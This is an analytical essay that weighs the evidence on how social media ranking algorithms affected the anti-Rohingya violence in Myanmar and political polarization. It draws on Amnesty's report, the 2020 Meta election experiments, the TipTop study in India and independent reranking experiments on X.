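Facebook commissioned and paid for its own assessment by BSR, a non-profit consultancy that advises companies on human rights. BSR kept editorial control over the report, *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). It found that a minority of users were using Facebook to incite violence and that posts had been linked to offline violence, but that the relationship between the posts and the violence was "not fully understood". Human rights experts criticized BSR for leaving out the effects of ranking.

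When Facebook published the assessment in November 2018, it conceded that before that year "we weren't doing enough to help prevent our platform from being used" to incite violence, as Columbia Journalism Review reported. It also said it was now taking the right corrective actions, including hiring more moderators. In these statements, Facebook admitted that it had failed to stop other people from misusing its service, but it didn't concede that its own software had helped spread their posts, or estimate how much violence resulted.

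Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) argued that Facebook's algorithms had "proactively amplified" incitement against the Rohingya, and that better moderation alone could not have solved the problem. It drew on the documents that Frances Haugen had copied and on interviews with refugees and activists. It concluded that the company had contributed substantially to the abuses and owed the survivors a remedy. Some Facebook staff had held a similar view. An internal document from March 2020 argued that ranking posts "makes us responsible for any harm caused by exposure to that content". The document made a moral argument and did not measure what the ranking did in Myanmar.

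Lawyers seeking compensation for the Rohingya filed parallel civil suits against Meta in Britain and the United States in December 2021. Both were active when Amnesty published its report in September 2022. Meta cited litigation when it declined to tell Amnesty what it had done before 2017 to keep its algorithms from amplifying hatred. Refugee groups in Bangladesh had separately asked Meta to fund a $1 million education project. A trial could force Meta to disclose data about its ranking, but a dismissal or settlement probably would not.

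### Propaganda, moderation and access

Facebook could have contributed to the violence in at least four ways: by hosting the army's propaganda, failing to remove hate speech, being most people's only source of online news, and ranking hateful posts higher than a neutral feed would have. The evidence for the first three is much better than for the last.

The military's propaganda on Facebook is well documented. According to a *New York Times* investigation that Amnesty cites, hundreds of military personnel ran fake accounts and pages about news and celebrities, and filled them with inflammatory posts timed for when most people were online. By the end of 2017, two pages belonging to the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, had over 1.3 million and 2.7 million followers. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, examines the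 military's role through material posted on 43 Facebook pages between July and December 2017. A chronological feed would also have shown such pages' posts to their followers.

Facebook's moderation was inadequate. In mid-2014 it had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, who worked in Dublin. In April 2018 it had five Burmese speakers for 18 million users, according to the journalists Cecilia Kang and Sheera Frenkel. Facebook told US legislators that June that it had added "dozens more" over two years, but it has never disclosed how many it had during the violence. The UN mission reported to Facebook a post that had drawn calls to kill a human rights defender. Facebook replied four times that the post broke none of its rules, and removed it weeks later only after a contact inside the company intervened.

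Activists had warned Facebook about hate speech since 2012, according to the Myanmar Internet Project's *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022). In 2017 some of them tested how quickly the company handled reports and found that it usually took more than 48 hours to reply, if it replied at all. Such failures would have left hateful posts online however Facebook ranked them. They also continued after the crisis. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements containing hate speech against the Rohingya, and Facebook approved them all. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) reports that monitors found 612 posts in a year with what the group calls actionable hate speech on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok.

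Facebook's dominance made both problems worse. It had an estimated 20 million users in a country of 50 million, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). The UN mission wrote that for most of these users, Facebook was the internet. People who saw false rumours there had few other places to check them.

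Studies elsewhere suggest that access to a medium can affect violence. Amnesty cites one from Rwanda, which found that killings during the 1994 genocide were 65 to 77 percent higher in villages that could receive a radio station broadcasting propaganda. Researchers could compare townships in Myanmar by when they got mobile internet, but the army flew in some of the worst perpetrators from elsewhere, so a village's coverage is weak evidence of what influenced the soldiers who attacked it. Neither comparison would isolate the effect of ranking, because the one in Myanmar would measure the effect of having Facebook at all, and radio had no ranking.

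Some of the most direct links between Facebook and violence involved messages that people forwarded themselves, rather than the feed. In an open letter of April 2018, activists blamed chain messages on Facebook Messenger for at least three violent incidents. The messages warned Buddhists and Muslims of attacks by the other group.

### Evidence on the ranking

Amnesty's evidence specific to Myanmar comes mostly from before or after 2017. Riots broke out in Mandalay in 2014 after a false rumour on Facebook that two Muslim men had raped a Buddhist girl. Facebook then released stickers with messages such as "Think before you share" for users to put on hateful posts. Activists noticed that the stickers seemed to make these posts more popular, apparently because the algorithm counted each sticker as engagement. One would expect this from an engagement-ranked feed, but the activists couldn't see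 the ranking, and the stickers may have spread the posts in other ways.

The other main example is from 2020, when Facebook staff investigated a video by Wirathu, an ultranationalist monk whom the company had banned in 2018. They found that more than 70 percent of its views came from "chaining", in which Facebook automatically plays a suggested video after the last one ends. For comparison, the same document gives chaining's share of all the time people in Myanmar spent on video as 40 percent in one passage and 53 percent in another. The video therefore seems to have depended on recommendations more than most, though the first figure is a share of views and the others are shares of time.

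Amnesty relies on testimony for 2017 itself. An aid worker who had received death threats on Facebook recalled that the vilest posts seemed to be the most prominent, and that he never saw calls for calm in his feed. He can credibly report what appeared on his screen, but neither he nor anyone else could see what a different ranking would have shown. Victoire Rio, a digital rights researcher, found that networks linked to the army and to Buddhist nationalists used clickbait headlines and asked readers to like and share their posts. This shows that they were trying to exploit the ranking, but not how much reach they gained.

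Payments to publishers may also have mattered. In 2016, Facebook began paying publishers in Myanmar according to clicks and views through a program called Instant Articles. Rio found that established news organizations ran six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook there in 2015, but only two in 2017 and none in 2018. Clickbait sites replaced them, and many spread stories such as one claiming that Muslims were hiding weapons in mosques. Some of their owners apparently wanted only the money. The introduction of Instant Articles is the closest thing in this case to a change in what Facebook rewarded that has a known date, but millions of people were coming online in the same years, and that alone could have changed which sites did well.

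Researchers would need Facebook's logs from 2017 to isolate the effect of ranking. They could use the logs to count how often people saw known hateful posts because they followed the page, because a friend had shared them, or because Facebook recommended them. They could then reorder the same candidate posts by date and count how many hateful ones users would still have seen. A comparison with Myanmar users kept on a chronological feed that year would be better evidence, if Facebook had such a group.

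Facebook (2018) later added a note to its statement about the BSR assessment, saying it had begun giving UN investigators data preserved in 2018. Copies of deleted pages can show what the army published, but investigators would need ranking records to determine how prominently the feed showed those posts. Even those records would measure only exposure, and linking exposure to killings would also require evidence of what soldiers, commanders and local men had seen and whether it affected their actions.

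### Random posts in place of ranked ones

The closest experiment on ranking and hate took place in India, where researchers have linked online misinformation to deadly attacks on Muslims. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a TikTok-like video and image platform that she calls TipTop. It has about 200 million users and ranks posts to maximize the time people spend on it. From February to December 2023, the platform showed a random group of users randomly chosen posts in their own language, while a control group kept the ranked feed.

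The number of users differs between versions of the paper. Kalra (2024), a November 2024 draft, gives 5 million, with 1 million receiving random posts and 4 million in the control group. The March 2025 version gives 8 million, split into 2 million and 6 million. The main effects are the same in both. The estimates in the 2025 version come from a smaller sample of 231,814 active users of the Hindi service.

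Kalra used Google's Perspective software to identify "toxic" posts, meaning rude or disrespectful ones likely to drive people out of a discussion. Most of the toxic posts about politics were anti-Muslim, but the category also includes other abuse. The table shows first-month results for all users and for the fifths of users whose feeds had previously contained the most and the least toxic material.

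| | All users | Most toxic feeds | Least toxic feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed with ranking | 19 | 38 | 10 |
| Change in toxic posts viewed | −27% | −49% | 3 more posts |
| Change in toxic posts shared | −20% | −34% | No increase |
| Change in all posts viewed | −14% | −23% | No decrease |

Ranking therefore exposed people to more toxic posts than a random feed would have, but the average user would still have seen about 14 of the 19 toxic posts in a random feed. Based on these averages, toxic posts fell from about 7.7 to 6.5 percent of everything people viewed, so roughly half of the 27 percent drop came from a change in the mix of posts and the rest from people viewing fewer posts. Time on the platform fell by 35 percent, which helps explain why a company would not switch to a random feed voluntarily.

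The ranking also gave more toxic posts to people who had engaged with such posts before and fewer to people who had not. If Facebook's feed worked the same way in Myanmar, it would have shown hateful posts mainly to people already receptive to them, which is close to what Sidoti now believes. That could be more dangerous than spreading the posts evenly, since those people may be more likely to act on them.

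When their feed became milder, users who had seen the most toxic posts spent less time on TipTop and told surveyors that they were spending more on other platforms. They also shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they still saw. Across all users, this proportion rose by 18 percent. Kalra concludes that people seek out material that suits their tastes. Users did search more, but only 0.004 percent of shared posts came from searches, so most of the effect must come from what people chose to share from the random feed.

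In a survey of more than 8,000 users after the experiment, political attitudes did not differ detectably between the two groups. Kalra says the survey could rule out differences as small as 5 percentage points. This is evidence against the idea that ranking makes people more hostile within a short time, at least in a fairly calm period.

The TipTop experiment is much weaker evidence about Myanmar. TipTop's users mostly respond to posts by strangers, whereas Facebook spreads posts through friends, pages and groups. The experiment affected only 1 percent of TipTop's users, too few to alter the supply of posts, which years of ranking had already shaped. It also could not measure violence.

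### How much of the violence ranking explains

Interviews with survivors and satellite images show when and where the violence happened, and there is no serious dispute that the army killed thousands of people. But nobody has matched the timing of the violence to a change in Facebook's feed. There is also no evidence of what would have happened in Myanmar if Facebook had ranked posts differently, and the company has admitted only that it failed to prevent misuse. The collapse of moderation is closer to an identifiable failure, since activists, UN investigators and eventually Facebook agreed that the company had done too little.

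Amnesty's conclusion that Facebook contributed substantially is therefore more convincing for the company's conduct as a whole than for its ranking. The army had organized similar operations in 2016 and prepared for those of 2017 in advance. If ranking increased the death toll, it probably did so more by building public support for the army or encouraging the Rakhine men who joined in some of the killing than by prompting the decision to attack. Even 1 percent of 10,000 deaths would be 100 people, but the available evidence cannot show whether the share due to ranking was larger than that or zero.

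## The Facebook and Instagram experiments during the 2020 US election

On the Indian platform that Kalra studied, replacing ranked posts with random ones did not detectably change users' political attitudes. Meta and a group of outside academics had already run comparable tests in the United States. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, before and after the presidential election, they altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of thousands of consenting Americans and asked them about politics. They published the first results in July 2023, and Meta has since cited them as evidence that its platforms influence politics less than many people assume. Critics reply that Facebook's feed was unusually tame that autumn, and that such experiments could miss most of social media's effects on a country.

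### Who controlled what

Meta researchers started the project by approaching Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who worked with 15 other academics. University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* describes the terms. The academics proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could refuse a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Meta could not suppress findings, and the lead academic authors had final control over the text. Meta funded the research but did not pay the academics. The team filed its analysis plans before it had the data, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

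Meta kept more control over the data. A later paper from the project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, explains that Meta and the survey organization NORC collected the data and Meta wrote the code for processing the raw platform records. The outside researchers reviewed and approved this code, so they could check what Meta did with the records. But they relied on the company to tell them what else was happening to the feed. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called the arrangement "independence by permission". Jackson (2024) quotes this phrase in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* as a reason to demand access by law.

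### Three changes to the feed

Three experiments each changed some users' feeds for three months and compared those users with a control group on the default feed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). The same lead authors also ran an experiment that removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds (*Reshares on social media amplify political news*, 2023). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues demoted, for some Facebook users, every post from friends, groups and pages that Facebook's software judged to share the user's political leaning (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

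The table gives the results for Facebook.

| | Chronological feed | No reshares | Less from like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political share of the feed | Up 15% | Down almost 20% | Slightly down |
| Share from untrustworthy sources | Up 69% | Down 31% | Down 28% |
| Use of Facebook | About a fifth less time | Fewer clicks and reactions | No detectable change in time |
| Affective polarization | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change |
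| Knowledge or beliefs | No detectable change in political knowledge | News knowledge down 0.07 SD | No detectable change in belief in false claims |

The third experiment used a narrower definition of untrustworthy sources, covering only those that Facebook had identified as repeatedly posting misinformation.

The chronological test included about 23,000 Facebook users and a separate group on Instagram. The Facebook participants were heavy users. Those on the default feed spent 73 percent more time there than the average American user, and those on the chronological feed spent 37 percent more, about a fifth less time than the default group. The chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources from 2.6 to about 4.4 percent and reduced uncivil posts, which averaged 3.2 percent of the feed, by 43 percent. As on Twitter, the ranked feed showed more uncivil content than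 the chronological one, but it showed less from untrustworthy sources, at least that autumn. On Instagram, the chronological feed raised the share of untrustworthy content by 22 percent and did not reduce uncivil content.

Facebook's 2018 formula had rewarded reshares heavily, and its own data scientists had linked them to misinformation. Removing reshares from people's feeds cut content from untrustworthy sources by nearly a third, but it also removed more than half of the political news. Andrew Guess, one of the lead authors, explained that trustworthy sources are even more common among reshares than misleading ones. People without reshares learned less about the news, a difference equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. The researchers are unsure how well that result would generalize to all Facebook users, but it shows that the surveys could detect a fairly small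 change.

Nyhan and colleagues first measured how much of what people saw on Facebook came from like-minded sources. For the median American user, the share was 50.4 percent, while 14.7 percent came from sources on the other political side. About one in five users got more than three quarters of what they saw from like-minded sources. Most of this material was not about politics, since political posts and news each made up about 7 percent of the median user's feed.

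They then demoted like-minded sources as far as they could without leaving some people's feeds nearly empty. Among 23,377 participants, the like-minded share fell to 36.2 percent, compared with 53.7 percent in the control group. On a typical day, that meant 92 like-minded posts out of 255 instead of 143 out of 267. More of the replacement posts came from politically mixed sources than from the other side. People were also more likely to click on, comment on or reshare the like-minded posts that remained, much as users in Kalra's study shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they still saw.

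Seeing fewer like-minded posts did not measurably change people's political attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues had chosen in advance eight attitudes to measure, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and views about election misconduct. Seven of the estimated effects were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations (SD). The eighth was a 0.056 SD increase in how consistently people favoured their own side's candidates, but it was not statistically significant. None of the 272 estimates for subgroups, such as people with strong ideological views or little political knowledge, were significant either.

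### How small an effect the surveys could detect

For affective polarization, the 95 percent margin of error in all three experiments was about ±0.03 SD, and every estimate was smaller than that. An estimate of 0.01, for example, would be compatible with any effect from −0.02 to 0.04. Nyhan and colleagues were more cautious, saying they could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on any of the eight attitudes.

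The titles and abstracts of the three papers barely conveyed these margins. "Not polarizing" is a stronger claim than "no average effect above a few hundredths of a standard deviation within three months", which is closer to what the researchers found. Guess gave a more careful summary, saying they found "limited evidence" that the effects of ranking had influenced attitudes and behaviour off the platform (Princeton University, 2023).

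Researchers also dispute whether ranking separates liberals from conservatives. Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and others compared the political news that 208 million American users could have seen with what Facebook's ranking showed them, and concluded that ranking increased segregation. In a 2023 exchange of letters, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, Solomon Messing objected that the increase appeared when they classified whole websites but nearly disappeared when they classified individual pages. González-Bailón and Lazer replied that even in the page-level data, ranking increased segregation among posts from users and pages, though it reduced segregation among posts from groups. Both sides accept that the result depends on the type of post. Messing also warned that Facebook's suggestions of friends, pages and groups could divide people before the feed ranks anything. None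 of the three experiments tested those suggestions.

### Emergency changes to the default feed

Around the election, Facebook made 63 temporary changes to its ranking, which it called "break-glass" measures, largely to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These altered the default feed that Guess and colleagues used as their comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues raised this problem in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), which *Science* published fourteen months after it published the experiment. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 percent after election day and stayed lower until early March 2021. They argued that the emergency measures might account for much of the default feed's apparent advantage over the chronological one.

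A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the experiment, the default feed contained 41 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. If the measures had reduced the default feed's share by 24 percent for the whole three months, the default feed without them would have contained only 22 percent less than the chronological feed. But election day came almost six weeks into the 13-week experiment, and counting the reduction only from then gives about 32 percent less. On these figures, ranking still did better than chronological order, but by a smaller margin than published.

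The calculation combines two definitions of untrustworthy content. Bagchi and colleagues used an outside service's ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts from accounts with at least two misinformation reports. A surge in false stories around the election may also have distorted the 24 percent figure.

The public knows little about most of the 63 measures. A leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write describes twelve of them. One reduced a post's distribution in proportion to its estimated likelihood of being hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 30 percent likely to be incitement would lose 30 percent of its reach. Others demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud, or publishers with low scores for news quality. Facebook withdrew the keyword measure on 30 November and the hate speech measure in early December, then brought both back after the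 attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Some of the emergency measures were therefore in force for only part of the experiment's second half.

In an online reply, Guess and colleagues stood by their conclusions but agreed that readers should not apply their results to feeds outside the study period. They stressed that the comparison was with "the feed-ranking algorithm used by Facebook at the time of the study", and that they had warned in their article that a different ranking system might give different results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Meta said it had been open about the measures. Wagner, the observer, said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the research team had not discussed them widely.

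*Science* published the criticism alongside an editorial by two of its editors, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024), but did not issue a correction. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief, told the *Wall Street Journal* that none was warranted. He added that, with another election approaching, the journal wanted people citing the paper to know of the concerns, according to the excerpt reproduced in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

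The reply reasonably defends the measurements, which accurately compare two feeds that people really had. It gives less support to citing the article as evidence about Facebook's ranking in general. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company could in principle improve its feed while researchers are studying it, but they offer no evidence that Meta did so. The measures had an obvious purpose apart from the study, and the press had reported on plans for them in October 2020.

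The measures probably matter less for polarization than for misinformation. Untrustworthy sources supplied only 2.6 percent of the feed, so cutting them by a quarter would change fewer than one post in a hundred. But Facebook was also demoting likely incitement and had stopped recommending groups less than three weeks old. All three experiments ran on the same dates, so they all tested changes to a feed the company had already tried to calm. If it succeeded, the experiments would tend to understate the effects of the same changes in an ordinary year.

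### From one user's feed to a whole country

The experiments provide fairly firm evidence that a person's hostility towards the other party will, on average, hardly change if they switch to a chronological feed, lose reshares or see a third less content from like-minded sources for a few months while everyone else's feed stays the same. A chronological option will therefore probably not make its users noticeably less partisan within a few months, as some regulators may expect. But critics of Facebook usually make a broader claim, that a decade of ranked feeds made the whole country more hostile.

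The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that the experiments were too small to test this larger claim. He thinks the aggregate effect of social media is likely to be 10 or 20 times what these experiments would measure, so a measured effect below 0.03 SD could still mean an aggregate effect of as much as 0.3 to 0.6 SD. Affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020, with the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties growing from roughly 25 to 50 points. An aggregate effect of 0.3 to 0.6 SD would be between about a quarter and a half of that rise.

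Three assumptions do most of the work in such a multiplier.

- **The change in exposure was small.** Cunningham describes the experiments as reducing a user's exposure to political content on Facebook by 15 percent. If the effect is proportional to exposure, removing all of it would have 6.7 times the effect.
- **Friends' feeds stayed the same.** Nyhan and colleagues changed the feeds of roughly 11,700 people, about one in 20,000 of Facebook's monthly users in the United States. Participants went on talking to friends and relatives whose feeds were the same as before.
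- **The experiments were short.** Attitudes had about six weeks to change before the average survey answer, by Cunningham's reckoning.

To illustrate how the assumptions combine, suppose, with invented numbers for the last two, that changing friends' feeds as well would increase the effect by half and that half of the eventual change occurs within six weeks. The multiplier is then 6.7 × 1.5 × 2, or about 20. If all of the change occurs within six weeks, the multiplier is about 10.

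The first factor depends on which content causes the harm. For political posts, 15 percent is a fair middle figure, since removing reshares cut their share by almost 20 percent and the chronological feed probably cut the total by about 9 percent, once the drop in time spent is included. But Nyhan and colleagues removed 36 percent of like-minded content, so if that is what polarizes people, removing all of it would have only 2.8 times the effect. If incivility causes the harm, the chronological feed probably removed more than half of it, which would leave a factor below 2. With the same invented values for friends and duration, the multiplier would be about 8 for like-minded content and 5 for incivility. Effects also need not be proportional to exposure. The first few hostile posts of the day might do most of the harm, or it might take many to do any.

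The factor for duration depends on how fast persuasion wears off. Suppose that the effect of seeing a post halves every *h* weeks, and that new posts keep arriving at a steady rate. After *t* weeks, the effect has then reached the following share of its eventual size:

share reached = 1 − 0.5^(t/h)

If the effect of exposure fades with a half-life of one week, a six-week experiment captures 98 percent of the eventual effect. With a half-life of six weeks, it captures 50 percent. With a half-life of a year, it captures under 8 percent, and the eventual effect would be 13 times the measured one. Nyhan and colleagues note that the effects of information on opinion are often small and temporary, which favours the shorter half-lives. But growing up with a feed may affect people differently from seeing a few more posts, and nobody has measured the half-life of that effect. Tucker himself told Marketplace's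 *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that the results might have been different if the experiment had lasted two years instead of three months, or if it had run when television and radio were not also full of the election.

Switching off an algorithmic feed may also fail to reverse its earlier effects. Researchers who later ran an experiment on X suspected that first exposure to an algorithm permanently changes how people use a platform, according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026). Nyhan and colleagues similarly acknowledge that, for ethical reasons, they only reduced like-minded content, and that an increase might polarize people more than a reduction depolarizes them.

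The experiments held participants' friends fixed and, as Milli and colleagues point out, also could not capture changes in what people choose to post, such as those European parties had described after Facebook's 2018 switch. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) recommends combining randomized trials with observational evidence, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do when they cannot experiment on the whole system.

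These are good reasons to doubt that the aggregate effect is as small as the measured one, but they don't show that it is large. Cunningham applies his multiplier to an upper bound on the effect. The data also allow a true effect in the experiments of 0.005 SD, and multiplying that by 20 gives only 0.1 SD. Cunningham also says the results are consistent with social media having caused all of the growth in American polarization, but with an effect of 0.03 SD, that would take a multiplier of about 37, nearly double the top of his range.

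### Polarization before and outside social media

Cunningham himself doubts that social media is the main cause of polarization, for reasons that have little to do with the experiments. American polarization had been growing for about two decades before social media existed. From 1996 to 2012, it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet, such as older people. Among a dozen countries that all took up social media, polarization rose in some and fell in others, with no clear connection to internet access.

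Americans also get partisan material from other sources. Cunningham guesses from Pew survey data that social media provides around a quarter of people's exposure to political news, and that cable television and talk radio provide similar levels of exposure to openly partisan material. About half of the country's twenty most popular radio shows are conservative talk shows. Research on other media generally finds small persuasive effects too, and earlier experiments that paid people to leave Facebook did not clearly reduce affective polarization.

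The evidence from before 2012 is strong against the claim that social media started the rise, but much weaker against the claim that ranked feeds have added to it since. YouTube began ranking by watch time only in 2012, and Facebook began weighting comments and reshares heavily in 2018. People who are not online can also absorb hostility that began there, for instance from a talk show host who uses Twitter. The comparison between countries does not rule out an effect from feeds either, because they might do more damage in a two-party system with partisan television than elsewhere.

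The long-run trend roughly limits how much social media feeds could have added to polarization. If polarization rose evenly from 1978 to 2020, only about 0.3 SD of the increase came in the last twelve years, when most Americans were taking up social media. Feeds could account for all of that only if whatever had driven the rise for the previous thirty years stopped just as they arrived. A contribution of 0.1 SD would fit both the trend and the experiments, and so would no contribution. To narrow that range, researchers would need to change the feeds of whole communities, or of new users, and follow those users for years. Nyhan and colleagues call for longer experiments and tests on new users, but when Jackson wrote in October 2024, Meta had no comparable partnership for that year's election.

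## Experiments run without the platforms' cooperation

By the 2024 election, researchers had found ways to experiment on feeds without a platform's permission. Four such experiments, run between July 2023 and February 2025, enrolled about 17,600 Americans on X, Facebook, Reddit and Bluesky. All four found small effects, though not all on the same outcome. The 2020 experiments had found no change in political attitudes.

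### How to test a feed from outside

The simplest method is to pay people to change a setting. X lets users choose between a ranked feed called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following", so researchers need only a survey company and a modest budget. But researchers can test only the feeds that X offers, and they mostly have to trust participants to stay on their assigned feed.

A browser extension gives researchers more control. When a participant opens X on a computer, the extension intercepts the incoming posts and sends their text to the researchers' server, which scores the posts and returns them in a new order. The extension doesn't work in the phone apps, where most people use social media, and it mainly rearranges posts that the platform has already selected. It also delays the page by a second or more, so researchers have to impose the same delay on the control group.

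Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles Twitter, lets anyone write a ranking and offer it to other users as a custom feed. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed that recommends posts about academic papers, and suggests running experiments on the people who already use such feeds. Researchers who write the whole ranking know exactly what it does. On X or Facebook, the company can change the default feed in the middle of a study, as Facebook did in 2020. However, Bluesky's users and posts may differ from those of the larger platforms.

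Running experiments without the platforms can also be expensive. For the largest of the four experiments, Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment, most of it on finding participants rather than paying them. They believe they used nearly all of the American consumer research industry's capacity for a few weeks.

### Turning X's ranking on and off

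Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, recruited active American users of X in July 2023. They randomly assigned each person to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them $2.50 for staying on it until a second survey about seven weeks later. About 85 percent of the 4,965 people who finished said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

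Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the ranked feed and 24 percent used the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the ranking on as well as off. The 2020 experiments had tested only turning it off.

People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed ended up with more conservative opinions than those who stayed on the chronological one. On an index of policy priorities and views about current news, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent range 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Of those who switched, 25 percent thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed. People who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to hold a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

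Turning the ranking off had no detectable effect on these opinions. The reported p-value implies an effect between about −0.03 and 0.06 SD, which rules out a reversal as large as the original shift. Neither switch detectably changed affective polarization or which party people identified with.

To see what the ranking promoted, Gauthier and colleagues asked some participants to install an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed.

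| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 15% | 17% |
| Liberal | 32% | 33% |
| From political activists | 21% | 27% |
| From news outlets | 27% | 11% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42% | 52% |

X's ranking tilted people's feeds to the right of what they had chosen to follow, but liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one in the ranked feed. The sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. Elon Musk had bought the company the previous autumn and would endorse Trump a year later. His ownership can't fully explain the tilt, because an earlier study had found a similar one when Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016.

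The ranking raised the conservative share of political posts more among Democrats (from 5.4 to 9.3 percent) than among Republicans and independents (from 52.4 to 54.2 percent), yet only the second group's opinions seem to have changed. Perhaps the posts persuaded only people who were already receptive, but the sample is too small to test such differences reliably.

The experiment is better evidence of what caused the shift than of whether the shift was harmful. A reader who shares the conservative view of the Trump investigations might call it an improvement. The loss of more than half of the posts from news outlets is easier to object to on grounds that people of both parties might accept.

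### Accounts that people go on following

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the one-way effect to the accounts people follow while using the ranked feed. That feed shows people posts by strangers, and they follow some of those accounts. When they switch back to the chronological feed, they still see posts from the accounts they added, so the ranking can continue to influence what they see after they turn it off.

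Following a few new accounts can greatly change a user's chronological feed. Suppose a user follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, and the ranking leads her to follow five activists who each post ten times a day. The activists are fewer than 5 percent of the accounts she follows, but they supply a third of the posts in her chronological feed.

The researchers could see which accounts 2,387 of the participants followed. People who had switched to the ranked feed followed more conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but did not follow more liberal accounts or news outlets. In the smaller group with recorded feeds, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking contained about 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed chronological. People who switched the ranking off kept following much the same kinds of accounts.

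This fits the explanation, but the experiment didn't randomly assign which accounts people followed, so the follows may have accompanied the change in opinion without causing it. It also had no group whose ranking was turned on for seven weeks and then off again, which would have tested whether the effect persisted in the same people. The asymmetry instead comes from comparing people who had chosen the chronological feed with people who had not. Those who had chosen it were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Weighting the groups to match on such traits left the results unchanged, but people who seek out an unranked feed may differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as a desire for control. Many of them had presumably used the ranked feed at some point since 2016, so the experiment wasn't necessarily their first exposure to it.

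The result also rests on a small part of the sample. The researchers compared 580 people who turned the ranking on with 626 who stayed on the chronological feed. The difference in opinion about the Trump investigations amounts to about 32 of the 580 people. Data on followed accounts exist for fewer than half of these users. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as the one on the combined index (p = 0.004), but the finding needs replication, ideally on a second platform.

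If the X finding holds, a study that only turns a ranking off can miss effects the ranking has already had. That weakens the inference from the 2020 null results that Facebook's ranking had never influenced anyone's political opinions. It gives much less support to the claim that ranking makes people hate the other party, because turning the ranking on didn't change X users' affective polarization either.

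### Moving hostile posts up or down

X's two feeds differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of hostile content. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only users' exposure to that content. Their browser extension used a language model to check each political post on X for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The extension flagged posts in which it found at least four of these features.

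Researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 and left their feeds unchanged for three days. For the following week, they moved flagged posts down in some participants' feeds and added extra flagged posts higher up in others. The added posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the reader's politics. Each treatment had its own control group. "We didn't remove anything," one of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern University, although few participants probably scrolled far enough to see the demoted posts.

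The detailed results are in the 2024 draft by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Warmth is measured from 0 to 100, and each figure is a difference from the control group.

| | Flagged posts moved down | Flagged posts moved up |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to flagged posts | −91% | +23% |
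| Warmth towards the other party, one day after | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |
| 95% range | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

Both ranges for warmth nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be tiny. But the researchers had registered the design in advance, and the two results point in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts are responsible. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 25 points, the effects are close to 0.1 standard deviations.

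Flagged posts made up about 10.6 percent of the 158 posts that participants saw each day. The first treatment removed roughly 15 of them a day, and the second added about four. Adding four posts apparently had as large an effect as removing 15. This would fit with adding hostility polarizing people more than removing it calms them, a possibility that Nyhan and colleagues had raised after the 2020 experiments, but the ranges are too wide to establish it.

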